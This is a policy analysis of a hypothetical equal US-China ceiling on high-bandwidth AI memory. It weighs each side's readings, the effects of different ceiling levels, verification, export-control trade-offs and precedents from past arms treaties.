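The Commerce Department published its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the rule the biggest tightening of technology controls in Trump's second term.

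Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer, with Xi calling for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on chips, computing power or memory. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

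Trump would also find it hard to win support for an agreement that looked generous toward China. He went to Shenzhen during a scandal over American chips reaching China, and his Cabinet was divided over the response, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had gained more than Trump from the year's three summits. If a ceiling cut American memory first, opponents could easily present it as another gain for China (inference).

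### American reading one: giving up a lead for nothing

Export controls have helped give the United States a large lead in HBM. A low ceiling would immediately cut most of its new supply, while Huawei carried on as planned. In return, China would promise not to install memory it cannot yet make and may never be able to. If CXMT's expansion failed, the United States would have given up most of its new AI hardware for nothing.

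This argument is even stronger if the next year or two are decisive. Rhodium Group attributes that view to the AI company Anthropic and many advocates of tighter controls, who think AI may soon be able to build its own successors. In their view, the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. An equal ceiling would take away much of that lead when it mattered most and restrict China only afterwards.

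Some members of Congress clearly want the United States to have more computing power than China, though nobody cited here was discussing a memory ceiling. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposing to hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The total would include both chips made in China and chips sold there, and officials would judge each export licence partly by how much it added to that total. Moolenaar wanted "an overwhelming and ever-widening gap". A treaty that started from equality would contradict that aim (inference).

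Anthropic has also called for slower AI development, and it shares the concern about the lead. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

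The best reply is that an equal ceiling would take away the American advantage in the quantity of memory, but the advantage in chip design alone would nearly meet Moolenaar's own target. If both companies filled the same ceiling in 2028, Nvidia's ninefold lead in compute per gigabyte would leave Huawei's new chips with about 11% of the computing power of Nvidia's (derived).

The reply is weaker for 2026. Under a ceiling of 100 million GB, Huawei's new chips would have about 36% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 64% with the 950PR included (derived). Moolenaar's limit also applied to total computing power, not to each year's additions. China's installed total is already about 14% of America's if chips are counted by location, but only 6% or 7% if counted by owner (derived).

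Moolenaar also endorsed Lutnick's goal of keeping more than half of the world's AI computing power in the United States. A ceiling on only two countries could defeat that goal, however much China conceded. American and Chinese purchases leave roughly 600 million GB of this year's HBM output for the rest of the world. If other countries kept buying that much each year, a ceiling of 100 million GB would give the United States only about an eighth of the new memory in use worldwide (derived). Its share would be smaller if Gulf or European buyers took the memory that American companies could not buy.

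Other critics doubt that the lead will last without a treaty. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that export controls have sped up the development of Chinese substitutes and cost American toolmakers sales that fund their research. If so, the lead will shrink anyway, and the United States would lose less than it seems by giving up some of it in exchange for a limit on China. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, challenges the idea of a short decisive period. It says people have been claiming since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away, and it disputes that the effects of such AI would spread almost at once.

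Both criticisms have some merit, but neither shows that China would concede anything in the first year. The first American reading is correct on that point for any ceiling above what China can install.

### American reading two: slowing the race while still ahead

A supporter of the ceiling would first cite the forecasts for 2028, when a limit of 100 million GB a year would cut deeply into China's domestic output. The United States would give up a lead in quantity that CXMT might erode anyway, in exchange for a limit on China's growth. It would keep its lead in design, which Nvidia and TSMC are still extending.

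Both countries would also have fewer chips for building more powerful AI, which would give researchers more time to make it safe. An American official who feared losing control of AI more than losing the race might accept the ceiling for that reason alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made part of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in companies, coordinating among democracies, and finally coordinating as far as possible with authoritarian governments. He wanted to gain time without sacrificing America's lead. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for American legislation.

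Amodei has not endorsed a memory ceiling, and his November plan could instead support restricting only China's memory supply. Rhodium Group points out that if AI is dangerous enough to need domestic speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. The firm treats this as an argument for the strictest possible export controls, which would slow China by cutting off its supply, without requiring its consent or an equal limit on the United States.

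Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, belongs to another group of critics. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies regard AI that improves itself as a normal stage of development. They think tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American hardware. If they are right, slowing both countries would address a problem that may not exist and cost Nvidia a lot of revenue.

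In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. An equal memory ceiling fits this argument awkwardly because it gives China equality in gigabytes but leaves it behind in compute. The equality might help Beijing accept the ceiling, while American supporters would value it partly for the compute gap.

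Slowing down also has public support. An AP-NORC poll, quoted by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. The quoted question did not mention China, so we can infer little from it about support for an equal limit.

The main objection to this second reading is that AI depends on more than chips. Rhodium Group's earlier note *Back to the Future* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek shook confidence in chip controls by building a globally competitive model despite them. Others replied that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally. The example suggests that a country can make considerable progress under hardware limits, though it does not show that such limits fail. A ceiling might therefore slow the race less than its supporters expect.

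The choice between the two American readings depends largely on what would happen without a treaty. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips from American cloud companies, the American lead falls to between three and five times by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the lead in 2030 is 17 times if China struggles to expand its chip production, but only five times if it succeeds.

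If both sides filled an equal ceiling, the American lead in new chips would be about ninefold in 2028. The ceiling would help Washington if its lead would otherwise be three to five times, but hurt it if the lead would otherwise be 17 times. The comparison is rough, because Rhodium Group counts installed and rented computing power, while the ninefold figure covers only new chips. Still, an American official who expected strict enforcement to work and Chinese factories to fall short would have good reason to reject the treaty.

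### Chinese reading one: making the shortage permanent

Beijing could see the timing of the cap as deliberate. The United States and its allies spent years buying as much HBM as they could while blocking sales to China, and Washington would be proposing a limit just as CXMT starts to make its own. Foreign suppliers would still be barred from selling to China, so China could reach the ceiling only with memory it makes itself, and would then have to stop expanding after a decade of state investment. Because American chips keep improving, equal memory would leave China further behind in compute each year.

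Beijing's reported request in August 2025 for looser HBM controls shows how much it values the memory. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) attributed the request to concern that the controls were making it harder for Huawei and others to develop their own AI chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not respond to a request for comment, so this is not a public position. The risk-analysis firm RANE said Beijing was insisting that any trade deal include HBM, and expected it to use the same mix of threats and concessions that had worked with rare earths.

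At about the same time, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which RANE attributed to a wish to strengthen domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the more powerful H200 as they tried to build their own chips. Beijing appears to have asked for memory while turning down Nvidia's finished chips. That makes sense if it wants memory for Huawei's processors more than computing power from any source (inference). If the controls stayed in place, an equal ceiling would give Beijing nothing it asked for in 2025.

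Chinese officials have long described American technology restrictions as a blockade meant to hold back China's development. When Washington announced its HBM controls in December 2024, China's commerce ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Before this September's summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. It found a consensus that more curbs would push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. On this view, a ceiling on domestic output would be worse than an export control, because China can respond to an export control by becoming self-sufficient, and the ceiling would restrict that too (inference).

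An American negotiator could answer that the export control causes the shortage and will probably continue with or without a treaty, so China should compare the ceiling with a future in which it still cannot buy Korean memory and the United States adds as much as it likes. Compared with that future, even a ceiling of 100 million GB would remove nearly all the new American supply, while leaving Huawei room to use more Chinese-made HBM than it does now.

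That is a good answer for the next year or so, but not for 2028, when the same ceiling would bind tightly and China would be giving up real factory output, assuming the forecasts are right. A permanent treaty would also make CXMT's later investments pointless, at least for HBM. The complaint is strongest against a low ceiling or a freeze at present holdings, and weak against a ceiling of 2 billion GB, which China would not reach before 2031.

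### Chinese reading two: the leader comes down first

Beijing could instead treat the treaty as a success. The United States would accept the same limit as China on a strategic technology and would make all the cuts in the first year, while Chinese companies could keep building. Xi could present the agreement at home as proof that Washington now dealt with China as an equal.

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests why an equal ceiling would appeal to Beijing. Xi twice described relations with Washington in terms of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He did not apply the phrase to chips or memory, but Beijing could easily describe an equal ceiling that way (inference).

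China's position on nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. Beijing has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before smaller nuclear powers join in. At the United Nations in 1982, Chinese diplomats proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first halve their arsenals. Beijing later replaced that figure with a vaguer demand for drastic reductions. When the Trump administration pressed China to join arms talks in 2020, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. By most estimates, the American stockpile was then more than ten times as large as China's.

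An equal stock ceiling on HBM would come close to what Fu described. At the end of 2026, a ceiling of 500 million GB would bring the United States down almost exactly to China's level. An annual ceiling fits the precedent less well because it doesn't affect memory already installed.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because China chose for decades to keep a small arsenal, thinking a modest number of weapons was enough to deter an attack. It is short of HBM because other countries will not sell it to China and CXMT cannot yet make it well, so Beijing might not accept 100 million GB as willingly as it accepted 300 warheads. An American sceptic would add that China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020 while Beijing continued to say that others should cut first, and would see that principle as a way to postpone limits on China until it has grown. An equal HBM ceiling would at least set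 China's limit in advance.

Beijing's own technical advisers could raise the most serious objection to the second Chinese reading. Equal stocks of HBM would not provide equal computing power, whereas equal nuclear arsenals can threaten roughly equal destruction. The United States would have to reduce its stock but could still do much more with the memory it kept. Chinese officials would have to decide whether equality on paper was enough reason to accept the cap, and their answer might depend on whether the public was likely to notice the remaining gap.

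### How the level of the ceiling changes the reading

A lower ceiling requires more of China but leaves the United States with a smaller lead. The table shows this for 2028, with Nvidia and Huawei standing for the two countries. The last column is derived and assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM.

| Annual ceiling in 2028 | Cut to Nvidia's HBM | Cut to Huawei's HBM | Nvidia's lead in new computing power |
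|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million GB | 97% | 63% | 9 times |
| 500 million GB | 83% | None | 17 times |
| 2 billion GB | About 30% | None | 67 times |
| No ceiling | None | None | About 100 times |

An American who cared most about slowing the race would welcome a ceiling of 100 million GB, because both countries would have to give up most of their planned memory. Beijing would probably like this ceiling in 2026 and resent it by 2028. A Chinese government that planned several years ahead would adopt the first Chinese reading from the start (inference).

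A cap of 500 million GB would make the treaty hardest for Washington to defend at home. On central forecasts, American opponents could accurately say until about 2029 that only the United States was cutting. Chinese officials would probably prefer this level because it would cut the American total sharply while leaving CXMT room to grow.

A ceiling of 2 billion GB would provoke less opposition on either side, but it would also achieve less. China could treat the limit as too distant to matter. It would do little for those who wanted to slow China and would hardly satisfy a Chinese leader who wanted the United States brought down to China's level.

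A freeze at present holdings would reverse the two countries' positions. The United States would keep its lead and scrap nothing, so the first American reading would no longer apply. Beijing would almost certainly call the freeze a permanent shortage, and with good reason.

### What each side believes about Chinese yields

The treaty's value also depends on how much HBM China would make without it, and the two governments have different information about that. Beijing can ask CXMT for its yields, although a company that depends on state investors may not report bad news promptly (inference). Washington has to rely on leaks, teardowns and intelligence.

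Yields matter most if the ceiling is near 500 million GB. If CXMT's overall yield stayed at about 25%, CXMT and XMC would make roughly 320 million GB in 2028, and the ceiling would not affect them. At a 50% yield, they would make about 660 million GB and have to cut output by 24% (derived). A ceiling of 100 million GB would force China to cut output that year even at a 14% yield, so the uncertainty about yields affects only the size of the cut.

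Suppose Washington believed that yields would reach 50%, while Beijing knew they were stuck at 25%. Both would have reason to sign a treaty at 500 million GB, because American officials would expect it to reduce Chinese output and Chinese officials would know they were giving up nothing. If the beliefs were reversed, the talks would probably fail even though the ceiling would restrain China, because Washington would not recognize how much Beijing was conceding.

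A quick Chinese acceptance should therefore make American officials suspicious. It would suggest that Beijing expected to stay below the ceiling, perhaps because CXMT was doing worse than outsiders thought. But Chinese leaders might also accept because they want to slow AI development to keep it under human control, the reason Xi gave in Shenzhen. Even so, American officials should check whether the treaty would still be worth signing if Chinese yields turned out to be half their estimate.

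American objections should be equally informative to Beijing. If Washington insisted on a very low ceiling, Chinese negotiators might conclude that American intelligence expected CXMT to succeed. They might then value CXMT's growth more highly and demand a higher limit.

### Whether export controls stay in force

If the controls stayed in place, Washington could tighten its restrictions on chipmaking tools after signing and keep CXMT well below the agreed cap. Beijing would then have a right to equal memory but be unable to exercise it. This possibility is the best support for the first Chinese reading, and promises of fair treatment from Washington would not remove it.

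American critics may also underrate how much export controls would still limit China under an equal ceiling, and they might describe the ceiling as giving up what the controls had won. If the ceiling were 500 million GB, the controls would keep China's additions in the first year to perhaps a fifth of its allowance.

If the treaty lifted the controls, China could move toward a ceiling of 500 million GB by buying foreign memory instead of waiting for CXMT to make it, provided that Huawei could also get enough processors. The treaty would then help the growth that some of its American supporters had wanted it to stop. The first American reading would become much stronger, and the main Chinese complaint would disappear.

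Lifting the controls under a ceiling of 100 million GB would have much less effect at first, because Huawei is already close to that level. Lifting them would matter more in 2027, when Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory will probably be gone and CXMT may still be struggling.

Beijing's preference may also be more complicated than its 2025 request suggests. Cheap Korean HBM would help Huawei immediately but would compete with CXMT for customers. If China still wanted self-reliance above all, it might ask for imports only until its own factories could replace them (inference). Its cool response to the H20 and H200 is consistent with that priority.

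### Why each side may misstate China's capability

Both governments would negotiate over estimates that many people have reasons to distort. Moolenaar's proposal, for example, would let American companies sell China chips slightly better than the best that China could make at scale, so a more favourable assessment of Huawei's technology would allow China to buy better American chips. But the proposal's 10% limit would count China's own production, so a high estimate of that production would leave less room for imports. The letter's terms therefore imply that Beijing would benefit from appearing to make advanced chips but few of them.

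Rhodium Group described the first of these incentives in 2025. If Washington loosens its rules whenever Chinese chips improve, promoting domestic chips also lets Beijing force further American concessions. The other incentives in the table are inferences.

| Question under negotiation | How Beijing would benefit from appearing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which finished chips may Washington sell? | More capable | Better Chinese chips make an American ban look pointless |
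| Should Washington restrict more chipmaking tools? | Less capable | Fast progress would alarm American officials |
| Is China giving anything up under an equal ceiling? | More capable | A limit on future output counts as a concession only if the output is likely |
| What allowance would a freeze give China? | Better supplied | A larger declared stock means a larger allowance |
| Has China stayed under a ceiling already in force? | Less well supplied | Undeclared memory would not count toward the limit |

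CXMT, which left HBM out of its share prospectus, needs to avoid provoking new American restrictions, while Huawei needs to persuade customers to wait for the chips it announces. An analyst who follows only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about China, even if both companies are telling the truth.

In the United States, people who want to sell chips to China benefit from high estimates of Huawei's output, since a ban achieves little if Chinese buyers have a good alternative. Low estimates help those defending existing controls. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" while describing the administration's chip policy as very firm. He may well be right, but the claim suited his argument. Some of these incentives would reverse in treaty talks. American supporters of the ceiling would want to emphasise CXMT's growth to make China appear to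 be giving something up, and opponents would want to dismiss it.

Estimates of Chinese and American AI chip numbers for 2025 vary widely. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips domestically that year, and compared it with about 14 million chips that American companies were deploying, a ratio of 70 to 1. Epoch AI's figures are 800,000 Huawei chips and 4.5 million Nvidia chips, a ratio of less than 6 to 1 (derived).

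Much of the difference comes from what the Chinese and American figures include. Rhodium Group explained that estimates of 700,000 or more included processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through other Chinese companies, while the Commerce figure covered only what China could make itself. The American totals also cover different groups of companies. An official could cite a real source for either ratio, and the two ratios give very different impressions of China's strength.

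Some errors would remain even if everyone were honest. Triolo points out that American controls forced American companies to withdraw their staff from Chinese chip factories, which drastically reduced what the industry knew about progress inside them. The controls that created the shortage have also made it harder for Washington to judge how long it will last.

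## Choosing terms that change who bears the burden

Under an equal annual ceiling, the United States has to cut first, and China has to cut only if its own output grows past the limit. Negotiators who could not accept that could set a different limit for each country, change the limits over time, count some gigabytes more heavily than others, or offer something in exchange for accepting the ceiling, such as access to Korean memory.

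The table applies several of these terms to Nvidia's plans (1.7 billion GB in 2026 and 2.9 billion in 2028) and Huawei's (86 million and 267 million). All the results are derived, and the levels are only examples.

| Annual terms | Nvidia, 2026 | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2028 | Huawei, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 500 million GB | Cut of 70% | No cut | Cut of 83% | No cut |
| Fixed ratio: 1 billion GB for the US, 200 million for China | Cut of 40% | No cut | Cut of 66% | Cut of 25% |
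| Ratio that has moved from 5 to 1 in its first year to 4 to 1 by 2028 | Cut of 40% on first-year terms | No cut | Cut of 66% | Cut of 6% |
| Equal ceiling of 500 million GB, weighted by compute per gigabyte | Cut of 89% | No cut | Cut of 98% | No cut |
| Equal ceiling of 500 million GB, with HBM imports allowed | Cut of 70% | May add 414 million GB | Cut of 83% | May add 233 million GB |

### A fixed ratio

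A ratio between the American and Chinese caps limits neither country unless the treaty also sets the size of the caps. A five-to-one ratio, for example, could mean 5 billion GB for the United States and 1 billion GB for China. On present forecasts, neither Nvidia nor China's memory makers would have to cut back before 2030 under those caps.

With an American allowance of 1 billion GB, China would get 200 million, more than twice the HBM in Huawei's chips this year. Beijing could call this 5-to-1 ratio a gain, since Nvidia's new chips carry about 20 times as much HBM as Huawei's. Washington would keep its lead in both memory quantity and chip design. Together, these leads would give Nvidia about 45 times Huawei's new computing power in 2028 (derived), well beyond the tenfold lead Moolenaar asked for.

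A fixed ratio becomes a problem when the weaker side catches up. By 2030 Chinese factories could make about 1.1 billion GB a year in the central case, more than five times what a fixed ratio would allow (derived). Beijing would then have to keep factories idle to honor a bargain it made when it was weak. An early sign of trouble would be CXMT adding HBM lines that the agreement did not allow it to use. At present yields, making 200 million GB a year takes about 41,000 wafers a month (derived), so an inspector who saw equipment arriving for 80,000 should ask what it was for.

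### Five to one, converging to two to one

A converging ratio is meant to avoid this by giving the weaker side a larger share later. Suppose the ratio starts at 5 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 4 to 1, 3 to 1 and then 2 to 1 by 2030, with the American allowance fixed at 1 billion GB.

The table below compares China's allowance with all the memory its makers could produce, because all Chinese chip designers would share the allowance. All figures in the table are derived. Chinese production is the central case for CXMT plus a tenth for XMC. Nvidia stands in for the United States, which understates American demand. Epoch AI gives the memory gap between Nvidia and Huawei only for 2026 and 2028, so Nvidia's figures for the other years are estimates based on steady growth at the same rate.

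| Year and ratio | American allowance | Nvidia's plans | Chinese allowance | Chinese-made HBM without a treaty | Whom the terms bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, 5 to 1 | 1 billion GB | 2.2 billion GB | 200 million GB | 171 million GB | The US only (cut of 55%) |
| 2028, 4 to 1 | 1 billion GB | 2.9 billion GB | 250 million GB | 323 million GB | The US (66%) and China (23%) |
| 2029, 3 to 1 | 1 billion GB | 3.8 billion GB | 333 million GB | 605 million GB | The US (74%) and China (45%) |
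| 2030, 2 to 1 | 1 billion GB | 5.0 billion GB | 500 million GB | 1,123 million GB | The US (80%) and China (55%) |

China's allowance rises every year, but on these forecasts its factories' output grows much faster, so China has to give up a larger share of that output each year. A Chinese official who looked only at the ratio would think the burden was easing.

The result depends heavily on CXMT. The next table shows China's cut under other assumptions (all derived).

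| Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | None | 23% | 45% | 55% |
| CXMT six months late | None | None | 23% | 41% |
| Half the forecast wafers | None | None | None | 11% |
| Yield of 50% from January 2028 | None | 62% | 73% | 78% |

In 2027 the cap would leave China room for 29 million GB of memory beyond its own output, or about 200,000 imported H200s (derived). If China imported more than that, the cap would constrain it in the treaty's first year.

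Two treaties could set the same ratios but different allowances. One could double the American allowance to 2 billion GB, which would double China's too. China would then not have to cut until 2030, when it would have to cut by about 11%, while Nvidia's cut would grow from 10% in 2027 to 60% in 2030. The other could fix a joint total of 1.2 billion GB. The American allowance would then shrink to 800 million GB by 2030, while China's would rise to only 400 million (all derived).

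Washington would have its largest advantage in the first two years, which matters to those who think AI may soon build its own successors. Beijing would get a written path toward equality in memory, but it would still be far behind in computing power. If Nvidia's ninefold lead in compute per gigabyte held after 2028, a 2-to-1 memory ratio would give the United States about 18 times as much new compute as China (derived).

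The last steps are the most likely to fail. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a successor who had not signed the treaty would have to let China's allowance rise by half in a single year. A US request to postpone a step would be the clearest warning of failure. The treaty would also have to specify what happens in 2031. Otherwise, both sides would spend 2030 preparing to expand.

### Sparing the chips already installed

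An annual ceiling can leave every existing chip in place. With an equal limit of 500 million GB a year from 2027, installed memory would still grow from about 2.9 billion to 3.9 billion GB in the United States by the end of 2028, and from 460 million to about 950 million GB in China. The American lead would narrow from 6.3:1 to about 4:1 (derived), whereas it would widen without a treaty.

American companies would keep the memory they had paid for, so the treaty would be much easier to sell in Washington than one that required scrapping two-thirds of the country's memory. The American lead, to which Chinese negotiators might object, would not last long, because AI chips wear out or become too slow to be worth running. If they last five years, everything installed before 2027 will be gone by the end of 2031. The United States would then hold five years' allowance, or 2.5 billion GB. China,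 which could not fill its allowance until 2029, would hold about 2 billion GB (derived). The annual ceiling would then work much like an equal ceiling on each country's total stock, and nobody would have to draw up a list of chips to destroy.

Both sides would have a reason to add memory quickly before the cap takes effect. Nvidia is shipping about 140 million GB a month, so a six-month gap between signing and entry into force would let it ship 840 million GB, nearly twice China's whole fleet (derived). Chinese buyers rushed in the same way before the December 2024 export control. A jump in monthly shipments after signing would reveal such a rush, and the simplest remedy is to count additions from the day of signature.

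Replacing failed chips could also let companies add compute under the cap, though more slowly. If the treaty let a company replace a failed chip without using its allowance, the company could report a working H100 as failed and install Rubins with the same total memory, which have about 2.5 times the compute per gigabyte (derived). Inspectors should be suspicious if a country's oldest chips start failing much faster than the same models do elsewhere.

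### Weighting each gigabyte by the compute behind it

A weighted ceiling would offset the American advantage in chip design. For example, a gigabyte in a Huawei chip could count as one, and a gigabyte in an Nvidia chip as 2.7 in 2026 and about 9 in 2028, to match the difference in compute per gigabyte. Under an equal ceiling of 500 million weighted gigabytes, Nvidia could use about 185 million GB in 2026 and 55 million in 2028 (derived).

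Beijing would like this weighting, since it removes the objection that an equal cap in gigabytes is only nominally equal. Washington would see it as punishing American companies for designing better chips, but might accept it if the treaty also set a ratio between the two countries' limits. A weighted limit of 10 to 1, with 500 million for China, would write Moolenaar's target for China's share of compute into the treaty. Nvidia would not have to cut in 2026, but by 2028 its allowance would fall to about 550 million GB, a cut of 81% (derived).

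Full weighting also gives up the main advantage of counting memory, which is that an inspector can count the stacks. Multiplying gigabytes by compute per gigabyte cancels out the gigabytes and leaves a limit on computing speed, which depends on how the chip is rated, as with Rubin's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. If the weights followed bandwidth instead of compute, they would hardly matter in 2026, because the two companies' bandwidth per gigabyte is nearly the same.

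Companies would design chips around the formula, as Nvidia did when it cut the H20's speed to satisfy export rules. A maker could also ship a chip with part of its processor switched off and turn it on later. Inspectors could catch this by running their own tests on chips already in use. A growing difference between rated and measured speed would mean the weights had stopped working. The weights would also stop working if they were updated too late. If the treaty kept the 2026 weight of 2.7 until 2028, Nvidia would regain a lead of about 3.4-fold in compute (derived).

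### Trading export relief for an equal ceiling

Beijing might accept an equal cap in return for looser HBM controls. In August 2025 it wanted those controls eased as part of a trade deal, and Republic World's *China Seeks US AI-Chip Export Control Relaxation Amid Trade Deal Negotiations* adds that the Chinese side, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had raised HBM in some of the three rounds of trade talks held by then. If Washington let Korean makers sell to China up to the cap, China would have an allowance it could use.

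In 2026 a ceiling of 500 million GB would leave Huawei room to import 414 million GB. It could not use that much at once. If all 1.5 million chips it is making this year carried 144 GB of HBM, they would need only 216 million GB (derived). By 2028 Chinese makers might supply 323 million GB in the central case, and imports could fill the remaining 177 million. The US lead in new computing power that year would be ninefold if Huawei could fill the ceiling, compared with 17-fold if it had only Chinese memory.

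In return, the ceiling would restrain China from the start rather than only after CXMT expanded its output. China could import the difference between its own output and the ceiling, so each extra gigabyte CXMT produced would reduce the import allowance by one gigabyte. China's total supply would then be about the same whether CXMT's yield was 20% or 50%, as long as its output stayed below the ceiling. This is the strongest argument for the trade, because yield is the figure Washington knows least about. Cheap Korean stacks would also give CXMT less reason to expand HBM production, particularly while it earns more from ordinary memory.

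South Korea would have its own reason to support the trade. The ceiling would reduce sales by Nvidia's suppliers by about 1.2 billion GB a year, and sales to China could replace up to about a third of that (derived).

Washington would first have to decide whether it is willing to trade away the HBM control. Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chipmaking permanently, from transactional ones, which Washington imposes to use in bargaining. It classes restrictions on chipmaking machines as foundational and some restrictions on design software as transactional. The HBM control began as an attempt to slow China's progress on AI chips, so it looks foundational (inference), but a control's category can change. Officials said in July 2025 that the ban on Nvidia's H20 had been a bargaining chip all along, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked its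 removal to rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be no such exchange.

The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department first made it public, according to Morrison Foerster. Chinese negotiators will have noticed how quickly an American official could withdraw export relief.

The same rule may make the relief more valuable. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, before the rule appeared, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, Beijing will need more memory at home (inference). Huang has also returned as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump lobbied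 for it. A former CIA official told the newspaper that Beijing would see this as evidence that Trump believes in selling technology to China.

Either side could use timing to cheat the other. China could import all it was allowed, stockpile the stacks as it did before the 2024 control, and then leave the treaty. Once China had signed, Washington could find reasons to delay licences. The present trade truce suggests a way to limit both risks. In November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That suspension, American tariff relief and a pause on further Chinese rare earth controls now all expire on January 10 unless the two governments renew them. A memory treaty could require that import licences be released every quarter and that loose stacks be counted as soon as they enter China.

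The import right would also give Beijing a reason to understate what CXMT makes. Inspectors would detect this if the memory in Chinese chips exceeded recorded imports plus declared output. A stockpile of unused Korean memory would suggest that China was preparing to leave the agreement, as would licence applications left unanswered for a quarter in Washington's case.

### Four arms agreements between unequal parties

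Governments have signed unequal limits before, and they have signed equal limits that required very unequal cuts.

| Agreement | Limits | Who had to give up more |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | The US offered to scrap 30 ships, built or under construction, and asked for 19 from Britain and 17 from Japan |
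| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | 1,054 land-based missile launchers for the US and 1,618 for the Soviet Union; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Mostly a freeze |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The Soviet Union: 1,846 missiles against 846 American ones |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | 20,000 tanks for each bloc in Europe, and equal limits on four other kinds of weapon | The Warsaw Pact: about 13,000 tanks against NATO's 5,000 |

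The naval treaty is the closest precedent for a fixed ratio. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew it would accept the lower figure, which shows how much a negotiator gains from knowing the other side's position. In return, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. An offer of Korean memory could similarly compensate for an unequal HBM ratio.

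The ratio held for about 14 years, but many Japanese naval officers regarded it as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It demanded a "common upper limit", meaning an equal ceiling, for all the main navies, and walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936 when the others refused. The treaty expired at the end of that year. A converging ratio might have postponed the break, though Japan's wish to dominate China and the western Pacific would probably have ended any naval limit. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, while CXMT can turn a wafer into part of an AI chip in about five months.

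SALT I, the first agreement between Washington and Moscow to limit long-range nuclear missiles, allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration could defend this because the United States had more warheads and more bombers, which the agreement did not count. Congress approved it in 1972 but attached an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the leaders of the two countries agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers.

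The Jackson amendment suggests that a weighted HBM ceiling would meet resistance in the Senate. A treaty that gave the United States 185 million GB and China 500 million might be fair in computing power, but a senator could attack it just by citing the two numbers. An equal ceiling in plain gigabytes would satisfy Jackson's demand for equal numbers and would not count the American advantage in quality. The comparison with missile treaties fails on verification, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot count HBM stacks.

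Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It accepted this partly because the treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. The treaty was also easier to verify because it banned the missiles completely, so any missile found after the deadline was a violation. Neither country would give up all its HBM, so inspectors would have to confirm how much each one had, which is much harder. The INF Treaty was also weakened by leaving out China, which built many missiles of the banned kind. American officials cited those missiles, along with Russian violations, when the United States withdrew in 2019. An HBM cap on two countries would have the same weakness, since it would not limit any others.

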